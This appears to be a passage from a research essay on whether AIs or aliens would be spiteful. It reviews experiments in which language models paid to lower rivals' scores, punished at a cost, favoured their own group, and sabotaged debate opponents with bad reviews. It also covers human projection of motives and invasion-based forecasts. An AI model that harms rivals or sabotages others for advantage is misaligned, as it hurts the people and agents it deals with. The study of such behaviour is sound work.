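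*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation with language models in which aggression led to the aggressor's death. Some agents were told to care only about their own survival and reproduction. The instructions didn't tell them to attack one another, but one decided that another selfish agent was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it without provocation. It kept attacking for several rounds while the victim tried to arrange joint hunts with a coalition of more moral agents. The coalition killed the weakened victim and then the attacker, which had lost its only natural ally. This was one case in an artificial world, but it fits the argument that spite is a poor strategy when others can form coalitions.

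Macé and colleagues acknowledge that a general wish to impose large costs on others is rare in humans. Vengefulness is found everywhere, and spite towards outsiders is common enough to have played a large part in genocides, but both are aimed at particular people or groups. Competition between groups may explain the hostility to outsiders, and training AI agents in rival teams could produce the same hostility in them.

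Laboratory evidence on general spite is mixed. Several experiments found many people willing to destroy a stranger's earnings, but Watson and colleagues suspect that the design of these experiments inflated the numbers. In some, participants gave up nothing to do the harm. In many, the only alternative was to do nothing, so participants may have done harm out of boredom. Watson and colleagues instead let 346 people spend up to 10 points they had earned, with each point adding 3 to an anonymous partner's score or taking 3 away. Overall, people leaned towards generosity. They were less generous after reading that earlier players had been spiteful than after reading that earlier players had been kind.

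*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) reports a less comforting result from a different method. Participants chose repeatedly between two random divisions of points, which let the researchers estimate how much each person valued a stranger's payoff. Most people gave it a positive weight, about a ninth of the weight they gave their own. Ignoring their separate feelings about inequality, that is an *s* of roughly −0.11 in the formula above. But antisocial preferences were more common than earlier estimates had suggested, so general spite may be a minority trait in humans but not a negligible one.

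### AI agents in economic games

Economic games can test AI agents for spite in the same way, by letting them give up some of their own payoff to make a rival worse off. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models, all since superseded, to choose among four ways to divide points with another model. The table shows one set of options, with the last column calculated from the formula above.

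| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Best choice if *s* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 3/4 |

With options of this kind, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick shifted towards those that heavily penalised its rival, even when this reduced its own score. In another version of the game, Qwen-3-30B gave up 4 points to lower its opponent's score after an aggressive move by the opponent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B and gave ethical reasons, although A would have left both players better off. Mild spite could explain their choice, but so could a dislike of falling behind, since A is the only option that gives the rival more than the player.

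This is the most direct evidence that language models will give up points to hurt a competitor, but it does little to explain why. The instructions described the game as a 100-point evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind. A model that treated winning as its task would sacrifice points to widen its lead, even without any intrinsic wish to harm. The researchers also invented the rival's moves, and they acknowledge that the game is much simpler than real interactions.

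Punishment games come closer to testing for vengefulness. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had 4,068 AI agents and 1,159 adults watch someone divide 30 points with another person. The observer held 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. The game was anonymous and played only once, so the observer gained nothing by deterring anybody. The AI agents punished more often than the people did. Their punishment rose sharply between a 15:15 split and a 16:14 split, then stayed high as the splits became more unequal. Raising the number of points required to punish discouraged the AI agents less than it discouraged people. Asking the agents to report their emotions first made them punish more.

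Such behaviour resembles a taste for retribution, but the points were worth nothing to the models, and the researchers had given each agent a persona to play. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive than the other two to how many points they had to give up to punish. GPT-3.5 punished more when it had to give up more points, which suggests confusion more than outrage. If the agents learned to punish from people, the result is evidence of imitation and not of the effects of competition.

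Punishment by AI agents also doesn't always have the effect it has among people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents contributed to a common fund and could then pay to penalise one another. This option tends to raise contributions among humans, but it did not do so for models of any size tested. A model with 32 billion parameters mostly penalised those who gave little, as someone defending the fund would, but the researchers drew no firm conclusion about how size affects whom a model penalises.

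More recent work suggests that models learn whom to favour by watching others. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents from fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models into groups with arbitrary names. When an agent gave up nothing by sharing points, the group label alone often produced strong favouritism. When the agent could keep the points for itself, the label's typical effect fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2. Watching each group favour its own members for ten rounds had a much larger effect on most models. When agents instead saw their own group favour the other group, their favouritism reversed.

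GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models tested, split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after playing with other agents, and Claude Opus 5.5 was similarly even-handed. But Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented history of two polarised groups. Agents betrayed by a group member gave less to that member but didn't punish the rest of the group. The agents could withhold points but not destroy them, so the experiment measures favouritism and grudges, which can exist without spite.

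Low cooperation isn't evidence of spite either. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time. People who play once cooperate about 37 percent of the time. A player that cares only about its own points has a reason to defect, so GPT-5 Nano's record fits *s* = 0.

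The last of ten rounds is more revealing, because nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, so its earlier cooperation was apparently strategic. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in that last round. If a player expects its opponent to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 − 3*s* and defecting is worth 5, so it should cooperate only if *s* is below −2/3. Either the model gave its opponent's points at least two thirds of the weight of its own, or, as Affonso allows, it didn't reason about the end of the game.

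Affonso also found that cooperation rose from one generation of Google's models to the next and fell among OpenAI's smaller models, which suggests that each company's training matters more than any general tendency of intelligent agents. The setting matters too. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tended to cooperate over several rounds when the prompt presented the situation as non-zero-sum. In one of its games, firms decided how much to produce, a situation in which cooperation between sellers can raise prices for customers.

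Hostility among AI agents doesn't seem to depend on group size in the way the calculation predicts. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) studied debates in which models became excessively competitive, for example by giving opponents bad reviews to protect themselves. Increasing the number of debaters from 4 to 10 made no significant difference, but a fair judge reduced the problem. This doesn't refute the calculation, which describes what selection would favour over many rounds of training. The debaters were already trained and were reacting to a prompt, so anything they had learned about rivalry came from before the debates.

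Almost all of these experiments share that limitation, since they test models after training and the competition view is about what training does. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises an exception, in which El and Zou (2025) trained agents to compete for an audience's approval and the agents' harmful behaviour increased. That supports the idea that competition can corrupt a model, but the summary doesn't describe any agent trying to hurt rivals at a loss to itself. A direct test would train two copies of one model in a shared environment, rewarding one for its absolute score and the other for its lead over the rest. Researchers would then offer both copies a chance to take a loss in order to hurt a stranger in a game that nobody can win. If only the copy trained on relative scores accepted, competition would have produced spite in a model with the same human inheritance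 as the other copy.

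## Do people project human motives? The experimental evidence

People may predict a machine's behavior by imagining a human, whatever motives training or competition has given it. Psychologists have no aliens to use in experiments, so they have studied how people interpret the minds of gods, robots, chatbots and computer opponents.

### The human default

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors in *On seeing human* to explain why people anthropomorphise some things and not others. The first is the knowledge that comes to mind most easily. People learn what it is like to be human early and in great detail, and Phillips and de Visser describe this knowledge as the default for reasoning about any agent that people know less well. The second is the wish to understand and predict, which psychologists call effectance motivation. It should be stronger when an agent is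 hard to predict and the prediction matters, and Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) reported in *Making sense by making sentient* that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. The third is the desire for company, so people who lack connections to others should be more inclined to attribute a mind to a machine.

An alien civilisation or a future AI meets the first two conditions about as well as anything could. Nobody knows much about it or can predict it, and its actions may matter enormously. A chatbot also talks, and a humanlike voice makes people more likely to apply what they know about humans. The theory therefore predicts a great deal of anthropomorphism in forecasts about aliens and AI. It also implies that people with better knowledge, such as a primatologist who knows what a chimpanzee's grin means, should assume human motives less often.

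But the theory covers how much people anthropomorphise, not which human traits they will attribute to something. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, distinguishes two kinds of knowledge people might use. Egocentric knowledge comes from being oneself, and homocentric knowledge comes from experience of people in general. According to the review, the two are hard to separate.

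People can predict an alien's motives from their own or from those of people in general, and the two methods give very different predictions about cruelty. Few people think of themselves as cruel, so someone using their own motives should expect a fairly decent alien. Someone using people in general has massacres and wars of conquest to draw on, and may expect a cruel one. Evidence that people model aliens on humans is therefore not enough to show that they expect sadism.

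### God's opinions and alien bodies

The ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes wrote that if horses could draw, they would draw their gods as horses. Epley, Converse and colleagues (2009) tested a version of this idea in seven studies, reported in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric than estimates of other people's beliefs*. In the first four, Americans gave their own views on issues such as abortion, the death penalty and the Iraq War, and estimated the views of God, an average American and famous people such as Bill Gates and George W. Bush. The samples included commuters at a Boston train station, university students and 1,000 adults from a nationally representative database (Yong, 2009, *Creating God in one's own image*). In every sample, people's own views matched their estimates of God's views more closely than their estimates of anyone else's.

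Believers might have taken their opinions from their religion, so the researchers tested whether changing people's opinions also changed what they thought God believed. They gave about 145 volunteers either a strong argument for affirmative action and a weak one against it, or the reverse. Those who read the strong argument in favour became more supportive and more likely to think that God was in favour. In another study, 59 people wrote and delivered a speech about the death penalty, some of them arguing against their own position. Their attitudes shifted towards what they had said, and so did their estimates of God's attitude, but not their estimates of other people's attitudes. A final study scanned the brains of 17 people and found similar activity when they thought about God's opinions and when they thought about their own. With so few people, the scans add little to the evidence from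 the two experiments.

The experiments are good evidence that people's own views influence what they think God believes, but part of the effect may be consistent reasoning rather than bias. A believer who is convinced that the death penalty is wrong, and that God knows everything, has to conclude that God thinks it is wrong too. The believer doesn't have to conclude the same about Bill Gates. If the volunteers reasoned this way, they wouldn't necessarily expect an ordinary alien to share their views. However, many people imagine a superintelligent machine as nearly all-knowing, and the same reasoning would lead them to expect it to share their moral views. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason to doubt that conclusion.

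The volunteers were almost all American Christians, and they estimated opinions on public issues, not motives. If the result does extend to aliens and machines, we should expect people to think too well of them more often than too badly, because people who project their own values project values they approve of.

In a set of experiments in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward studied how people imagine aliens' bodies, though not their motives. He asked students to imagine and draw an animal that lived on another planet. Most drew creatures with eyes, legs, and matching left and right sides. When he told students that the animal had feathers, they tended to add wings and a beak. So they borrowed both the parts and the way those parts go together from Earth's animals.

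Some of what Ward's students drew may be sound biology, since matching sides and eyes at the front could help a moving animal on any planet. Inferring a beak from feathers is harder to defend, because a feathered animal doesn't need a beak. A forecaster could make the same mistake about motives. Told that an alien species builds warships, they might assume it is also proud and cruel, because all three go together in the human conquerors who come to mind. This is only an analogy, since Ward's students drew bodies and none of these studies tested people's predictions about what a strange mind would want.

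### Bad outcomes and the agents behind them

Other experiments test when people attribute an outcome to an agent. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, Morewedge (2009) had participants receive offers and judge whether a human or a computer had made them. Participants more often believed an offer came from a human when it was unusually bad for them than when it was unusually good.

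Someone with no bias could produce Morewedge's result by reasonable inference. A human partner who keeps the money has a motive to make a stingy offer and none to make a generous one. Suppose that half the partners are human, that humans make very stingy offers 20 percent of the time and very generous ones 2 percent of the time, and that computers make each kind 10 percent of the time. The probability that an offer came from a human is then 20/30, or 67 percent, if it is very stingy and 2/12, or 17 percent, if it is very generous.

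Morewedge therefore repeated the experiment with human partners who had no financial stake in the game, and the pattern remained. Greed could not explain a stingy offer from these partners. Participants may have kept applying a rule of thumb about greedy people, or they may have suspected ill will, but they were asked who had made the offer, not why. In two further experiments, participants took gambles that an impartial person might have influenced. They were most likely to infer interference when they lost, although they knew that winning and losing were equally probable.

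The gambling results suggest that people readily see agents behind bad luck. In the ultimatum game, participants who could blame either a mean person or a mean computer blamed the person, a result that people who worry about projection onto machines tend to overlook. A survivor of the destroyed city might likewise suspect that somebody was behind the attack, but this research gives no reason to think the survivor would suspect a sadistic machine.

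People also read intention into harm that an agent merely allows. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who starts a programme to make money, knows that it will harm the environment and says he doesn't care. Asked about this case, 82 percent of people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme helped the environment instead, and the chairman cared just as little, only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally.

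Of these findings, Knobe's is the most relevant to an indifferent AI, because the chairman's attitude is close to that of Bostrom's paperclip maker. If readers treat the machine as they treat the chairman, they will say it killed people on purpose. They needn't think it sadistic, since nobody thinks the chairman in Knobe's story wanted dirty rivers for their own sake. But describing the killing this way makes indifference easier to confuse with hatred, because in ordinary speech "it killed them on purpose" suggests hatred more readily than a lack of interest.

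*Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports that emotional information about a robot can make its actions seem more intentional. The effect appears both in people's explicit ratings and in their brains' automatic responses to the robot's face. The researchers worry that if bad behaviour makes a robot look more intentional, people could wrongly hold it morally responsible.

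### The myth of pure evil

In his 1997 book *Evil*, the psychologist Roy Baumeister described the "myth of pure evil", the tendency to believe that wrongdoers hurt innocent people chiefly because they enjoy it. He argued that most wrongdoers want money or power, are responding to what they see as an insult, or believe they are serving a good cause, and that only a small minority enjoy the harm. Victims find this hard to accept because they usually lose far more than the wrongdoer gains. If a man kills a shopkeeper for the forty dollars in the till, the money seems too trivial to be the reason.

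If people overstate sadism even in other humans, whose motives they know from their own experience, they could easily overstate it in aliens. But critics dispute Baumeister's claim that sadism is rare. They argue that wrongdoers have an interest in denying that they enjoyed themselves, so their own accounts are weak evidence. Critics also point to experiments. In 2013 the psychologists Buckels, Jones and Paulhus offered volunteers a choice of unpleasant jobs, including dropping live insects into a grinder that, unknown to the volunteers, left the insects unharmed. People who scored high on a sadism questionnaire chose the grinder more often. In a second experiment, such people were willing to do tedious work for the chance to hurt an innocent opponent. That is better evidence than a questionnaire because they gave something up to do the harm.

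Baumeister and Buhler disagree partly because they define sadism differently. Baumeister's definition requires taking pleasure in harm, and Buhler's doesn't. Baumeister would say that a zealot who thinks heretics deserve agony acts from idealism, while Buhler would call him a sadist. Sadism could therefore be rare by Baumeister's definition and common by Buhler's. People who imagine that a torturer enjoys his work may be wrong about that but still right that he wants his victim to suffer.

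*The 'Worst Motive' Fallacy*, by Walmsley and O'Madagain, reports an experiment relevant to Baumeister's claim about what observers believe. In it, 323 people read short stories about a character with one good and one bad reason for doing something. In one story, a politician plans to hire an engineer both because he needs work and to have him send misleading messages to her opponent's voters. The engineer refuses to send the messages. She can then either give him honest work or hire a hacker who will mislead the voters. Participants predicted which she would choose and rated each motive from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good). The worse they rated a motive, the more likely they were to expect the character to act on it.

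The effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and it has not appeared consistently since. *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, the published version, adds a second experiment with 967 people and more stories. The effect appeared again in the original stories but not in the new ones. One of the original stories was about a man on his way to rob a pensioner. Expecting the worst of him isn't obviously a fallacy, because he has already planned a crime that most people never consider. The second experiment did replicate another finding, that people who consider an act morally bad expect others to do it more often than they would themselves.

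That finding fits the distinction between egocentric and homocentric knowledge. People think worse of others than of themselves, so predictions based on "what people are like" should be darker than those based on "what I would do". However, the characters in the stories were all human, and their bad motives involved dishonesty, theft and similar wrongs more than cruelty.

### What people expect an AI to want

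In 2021, Karpus and colleagues found that people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human. Across nine experiments, participants played economic games against either a human or an AI. They cooperated less with the AI than with humans, and took advantage of the cooperation they expected from it. If people extended their dark view of others to machines, they should have expected the AI to cheat them.

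Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked about motives directly. In their third study, 299 people read about a bank that had put either an AI or a human in charge of checking that it followed ethical rules. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of ulterior motives was 4.36 for the human and 3.02 for the AI, a large difference (standardised effect size *d* = 0.89). A randomly chosen participant who had read about the human would give a higher rating than one who had read about the AI about 74 percent of the time.

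The scenario helped produce this result, because participants learned that the bank paid its executives according to profit, which gave a human executive a reason to look away but not the AI. People who rated the AI lower were therefore reading the incentives correctly, and may not believe that machines in general lack selfish motives. A later study of 601 people suggests that any such belief isn't very firm. When participants learned that the AI had previously put financial gain above its ethical guidelines, its average rating rose from 2.89 to 4.84, though a human with the same record still scored higher, at 5.34.

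So people seem willing to assume at first that a machine has no private agenda, and equally willing to drop that assumption after one bad report. Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021), in *Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, think we should expect this instability. They argue that humans evolved ready-made ways of thinking about tools, animals and people, and that because an AI fits none of these categories, people switch between them depending on how the machine looks. They also describe how humanising a machine can make it seem better than it is. In 2017 an algorithm picked a passenger to be removed from an overbooked United Airlines flight. No member of staff questioned the choice, and the passenger ended up with a concussion. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that the staff credited the software with unbiased rationality, but concede that a rigid company hierarchy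 might explain the episode just as well.

People readily blame an AI when it causes harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts. The story had three versions, which differed in how much of the plan was the AI's own, and a little over 50 people read each. The table shows the average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

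| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack accounts | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek power, and hacks accounts to pay for it | 73 | 49 |

Blame followed the choice of the harmful method. Participants almost equally blamed the AI in the middle version, which used criminal means only to carry out an errand, and the AI in the last version, which wanted power over society. If people cared a great deal about what an AI wants, they should have blamed the power-seeking one more. But nobody asked participants what they thought either AI wanted, so they may have found an AI's desire for power unremarkable or assumed that the AI running the errand wanted power too. In a follow-up, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, and people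 judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI when both did the same thing.

In 2021, the philosophers Stuart and Kneer tested whether people attribute something closer to malice to robots. Participants read about a human, a corporation or a robot that knowingly risked serious harm on a farm, then judged whether it had been reckless and whether it had wanted to cause harm. They attributed these states of mind to the robot about as readily as to the others, although Carro and Lagnado report that the robot received less blame. Participants were also reluctant to say that the robot "knew" of the danger only metaphorically. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes similar evidence from brain scans, in which thinking about objects activated the regions that people use to think about other people's mental states.

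Stuart and Kneer's result shows that ordinary people will attribute a guilty mind to a machine. It is weaker evidence about whether they attribute sadism, because someone who risks other people's safety usually isn't hoping for an accident. Participants judged the human and the robot similarly, but that doesn't mean they saw malice in either. Even someone who wants to cause harm, such as a hostage-taker, can want it purely as a means to something else.

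### Fear of AI without a motive attached

Surveys find that many people fear AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which 48 percent of American adults agreed in 2023 that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The survey doesn't show whether respondents were imagining a vengeful machine, an indifferent one or a careless government.

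Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments to find out which features of an AI make it seem threatening. In total, 2,702 people read about a fictional assistant called Corion. Some read that Corion could turn itself on, act independently and change its own goals, while others read that it could do none of this. Separately, the researchers varied whether Corion had feelings and sensations. Participants then rated statements, including one that AIs may be harmful to future generations.

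Autonomy made AI seem slightly more threatening in all three experiments that varied it. In the first, the effect size was 0.28, so a random reader of the autonomous version would report more threat than a random reader of the other version about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if autonomy made no difference. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, autonomy explained about 0.3 percent of the variation. Sentience raised the perceived threat in one experiment and had no detectable effect on it in the next two, although it strongly increased people's belief that Corion had a mind.

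This pattern is evidence against the idea that fear of AI is mostly fear of humanlike passions. A machine can't hate or gloat, as most people use those words, unless it feels something, so people who feared an AI's hatred should have been more afraid of a Corion with emotions. Instead, they were a little worried by a machine that sets its own goals, which an indifferent machine can do. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the emotions in the story were pleasant or mild, such as enjoyment of a cool breeze. All the participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. That is a good reason for a grudge, but the researchers didn't analyse any measure of whether participants thought Corion would want revenge.

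Open-ended questions let people bring up motives unprompted. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). They collected 11,790 usable metaphors and sorted most of them into 20 groups, including tools, brains, gods and thieves. To measure how human each metaphor made AI sound, they had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The metaphors became 34 percent more humanlike and 41 percent warmer over that time.

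Americans came to describe AI in terms that were both more human and friendlier. If anthropomorphism mainly meant expecting human vices, their descriptions should have become less warm. Of the unfriendly images, "thief" most strongly predicted distrust, and it suggests greed rather than cruelty. However, the question was about how AI works, so people may have thought of chatbots they had used recently. The same person might describe ChatGPT as a helpful librarian and still expect a future machine to be a tyrant.

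*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* (2025) reports interviews in which people feared being dominated or assaulted by machines. The researchers concluded that such fears rest on an unstated assumption that machines can intentionally assault people. They inferred this assumption from what people said, and an intentional assault can have many motives, as with the destroyed city.

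### Stories about hostile machines

Many writers blame fiction for such fears. Pauketat and colleagues point out that the word "robot" first appeared in a play in which the robots rebel, and Nyilasy and colleagues say that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* popularised the idea of machines with ulterior motives. This explanation is plausible. Epley and colleagues theorise that people use whatever knowledge comes to mind most easily, and for most people, the most familiar examples of a powerful AI or an alien invader come from films.

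There is little evidence that such films make people more afraid of AI. A survey showing that their fans fear AI more would not settle the matter, since fearful people may seek the films out. Researchers would need to assign the stories at random, and the closest experiment used factual articles instead. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 Americans answer similar questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of material. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, written with or without anthropomorphic language. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other mentioned only the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

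The humanlike wording had little or no effect on people's views on questions such as who is to blame for AI's mistakes or whether humans might lose control of it. The articles about catastrophe changed those views substantially and also led people to use more humanlike language when they described a chatbot in their own words. Fear of a machine may therefore encourage people to humanise it, as well as the other way round. One would expect fear to have this effect if people turn to a human model when prediction suddenly seems important.

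Hou and colleagues measured the effect within a single session, so it might have faded by the next day. They also acknowledge that humanlike language could have an effect through repeated exposure over years. Fiction could too, since few people encounter it only once.

Some experiments have in effect tested very short stories, though they weren't described as fiction. Corion is an invented character, and so is Ezal, an assistant in *The AI Double Standard* (2024) that some participants took to be a human and others an AI. Ezal behaved either immorally or neutrally. After reading about one AI's immoral act, people thought worse of AIs in general. An imaginary machine can therefore change opinions of real ones, at least for a few minutes. But no one has shown that a story about a *cruel* machine makes people expect cruelty in particular. The experiment by Tice and colleagues on language models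 tests the effect of such stories more directly than any experiment yet run on human readers.

### A test for the attribution of sadism

These experiments are good evidence that people use their own minds as a guide to minds they can't observe, and that they are quicker to see an agent or an intention behind a bad outcome than behind a good one. Neither tendency implies that people expect aliens or machines to be cruel, and most studies of the motives people attribute to AI found that they expect less self-interest from it than from a human.

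No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people attribute sadism to aliens or to AI. The closest test for machines is Stuart and Kneer's question about the desire to harm, and the closest experiment on aliens is about body plans. It is reasonable to conjecture that the public, or a group of forecasters, projects human cruelty onto such minds, but no measurement supports this yet.

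A simple experiment could test whether people project human motives. Participants would read the same account of a destroyed city, except that the attacker would be a human army, an alien fleet, an AI that had escaped control or a company's runaway machinery. Two questions about what the attacker would give up could distinguish the motives participants attribute to it, but asking whether it was cruel would not.

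| Would the attacker give up some of its resources to... | Sadism | Spite | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| make its victims' deaths more painful? | Yes | Yes | No |
| wreck the plans of machines that have goals but no feelings? | No | Yes | No |

A spiteful attacker belongs under "yes" in the first row because causing pain frustrates its victims' desire to avoid it. Participants would answer the same two questions about themselves and about an average person. The projection would be egocentric if their answers about the alien followed their answers about themselves, and homocentric if they followed their answers about the average person. A week beforehand, some participants could watch a film about a sadistic machine, and others a film about an indifferent machine that kills as many people. Comparing the groups would show whether fiction leads viewers to expect a particular motive or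 only makes them more alarmed in general.

Researchers would need about 270 people for each attacker, or nearly 1,100 for all four, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one autonomy had in Pauketat and colleagues' first experiment.

This design could show that people attribute more sadism to an alien than to a human army, but it couldn't show that they are wrong, since the alien is imaginary and has no true motive. To measure error, researchers need a mind whose goals they know. They could build simple game-playing programs that follow the formula for spite, and set the value of *s* themselves. Participants would watch an indifferent program, with *s* = 0, destroy a rival's stores because they were in its way. They would then bet money on whether the program would make an extra effort to destroy stores that were no longer an obstacle. Some would believe they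 were watching a person, some an AI and some a simulated alien. Anyone who bet on further destruction would lose money, and the difference in losses between the groups would show how much the error depends on what people believe they are watching.

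## Is human history a fair guide to extraterrestrial conduct?

Nobody can check a forecast about aliens the way researchers can check people's guesses about a game-playing agent they programmed with a known motive. *History*, a 2018 book chapter, opens with the writer Michael Michaud's remark that forecasters have only two methods, analogy with ourselves and probabilities based on human history. Both methods rely on evidence from a single species.

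### Columbus and the Americas

In 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking said in a television documentary that a visit from aliens would be like Columbus's arrival in the Americas, which "didn't turn out very well for the Native Americans" (Associated Press, *Stay home ET. Stephen Hawking*, 2010). He imagined advanced aliens as nomads looking for planets to conquer and colonise. His reason, quoted by Good Morning America, was that "we only have to look at ourselves" to see how intelligent life might become something we wouldn't want to meet.

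This comparison holds best for the gap in technology. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so any civilisation that reaches us is probably older and much stronger. It holds less well for motive. The astrophysicist Brian Koberlein points out that Europeans crossed the Atlantic specifically to subjugate and exploit, which may not be true of alien explorers. The conquerors could also use what they found, eating American crops and putting American workers into American mines.

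Visitors from another star might have no material reason to raid Earth. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, argues that a crew can survive an interstellar voyage only by recycling nearly everything, and that a civilisation with this technology could meet its needs more easily at home than by raiding inhabited systems. The historian Peter Turchin is less reassured in *Aliens*, because Earth might be "prime real estate" for other carbon-based life. One of his readers replied that empty habitable planets probably far outnumber occupied ones, and that settlers would avoid inhabited planets as "scorpion's nests".

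Much of the catastrophe in the Americas was also unintended. Turchin notes that Eurasian germs devastated the population, alongside deliberate conquest, enslavement and genocide. Alien germs could be just as deadly, or unable to infect us at all.

The forecast depends on which historical episode we choose. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning (2010), in *The History of Contact on Earth*, asks whether such cases are useful data or only rhetorical illustrations. The geographer Jared Diamond also cites our treatment of chimpanzees and gorillas, and warns that aliens might "stuff us as specimens for their museums". This comparison is closer than Columbus in one way, because it also involves two species. But people who stuffed gorillas generally wanted a specimen or a trophy, so the comparison gives reason to expect terrible harm but not hatred.

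### What the public expects

In YouGov's *UFOs and Aliens* (2024), a survey of 1,135 American adults, 41 percent thought aliens would probably be hostile and, on a separate question, 41 percent thought they would probably come in peace. Over a third were unsure on each question. Among people under 30, 53 percent expected hostility, compared with 26 percent of those aged 65 and over, who were much more often unsure.

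When YouGov surveyed 1,114 adults in November 2025, 43 percent thought aliens would likely come in peace, and the same share thought they would likely harm or kill people unintentionally. More than half expected new diseases. Twenty-nine percent expected a visit to have a negative effect overall, and 14 percent expected a positive one. Many people seem to fear a visit for reasons other than malice. YouGov didn't ask why aliens would be hostile, so the results can't show whether anyone expects cruelty.

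### An estimate from the record of invasions

In *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (2022), Alberto Caballero counted the countries that had invaded another between 1915 and 2022 and found 51 out of 195. The United States had the most invasions, with 14. He weighted each country's probability of invading by its share of the world's military spending, added up the results and divided by the number of countries. This gave 0.028 percent, which he treats as humanity's present probability of invading an inhabited planet.

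Humans can't yet travel to other stars, so Caballero projected the figure forward. From the growth in energy use, he estimated that humanity will become a Type 1 civilisation, one that commands roughly all the energy available on its planet, in 259 years. He assumed that such a civilisation could reach nearby stars. Invasions had become rarer by about 1.15 percent a year over the past half century, and he let that decline continue:

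0.028% × (1 − 0.0115)²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0014%.

Finally, he multiplied this by 15,785, an upper estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and got 0.22 malicious ones. To find the risk of sending a message to any one planet, he divided 0.22 by the number of habitable planets, about 40 billion. The paper reports the result as 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ percent, but the division gives 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ percent, a hundred times less.

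The choice of assumptions matters far more than this slip. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time while keeping the rest of the calculation the same.

| Assumption | Malicious civilisations in the galaxy |
|---|---|
| Caballero's own | 0.22 |
| Invasions stop becoming rarer | 4.4 |
| Invasions become rarer by 2% a year | 0.02 |
| What counts is whether *any* country invades, not the average country | 43 |

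The second row is the source of the Live Science headline *4 hostile alien civilizations may lurk in the Milky Way*. The last row reflects the fact that dividing by 195 gives the probability for a typical country, though it would matter little to the victims of an invasion which country was responsible. Together, these changes move the answer by a factor of about 2,000, and each is at least as reasonable as the original.

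The later journal version of the paper adds a second extrapolation, which combines an estimate of an advanced civilisation's IQ with the correlation between intelligence and aggression in humans, and finds a negligible probability of attack. But humans share a brain design, so a correlation among them is weak evidence about minds with a different design. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is also a reason to doubt that greater intelligence makes a mind gentler.

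The world's 195 countries amount to only one case as evidence about civilisations in general, because they all belong to one species, and many fought in the same world wars and copied one another's armies. Suppose the fraction of civilisations that invade others is equally likely, beforehand, to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and that humanity is a random draw which turned out to be an invader. The best estimate of the fraction is then two thirds, but the range that has a 90 percent chance of containing it runs from 22 to 97 percent. Human history therefore shows that at least one civilisation invades others, but is weak evidence of how common such civilisations are.

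Caballero's title also refers to malicious civilizations, but his list of invasions doesn't include the invaders' motives, so it can't distinguish malice from fear or greed.

### Harm without ill will

In *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman collected as many scenarios as they could and sorted them by their effect on people. They thought earlier writers had jumped to conclusions by considering only one or two outcomes, often ones that reflected the writers' own hopes and fears. They did not try to estimate probabilities.

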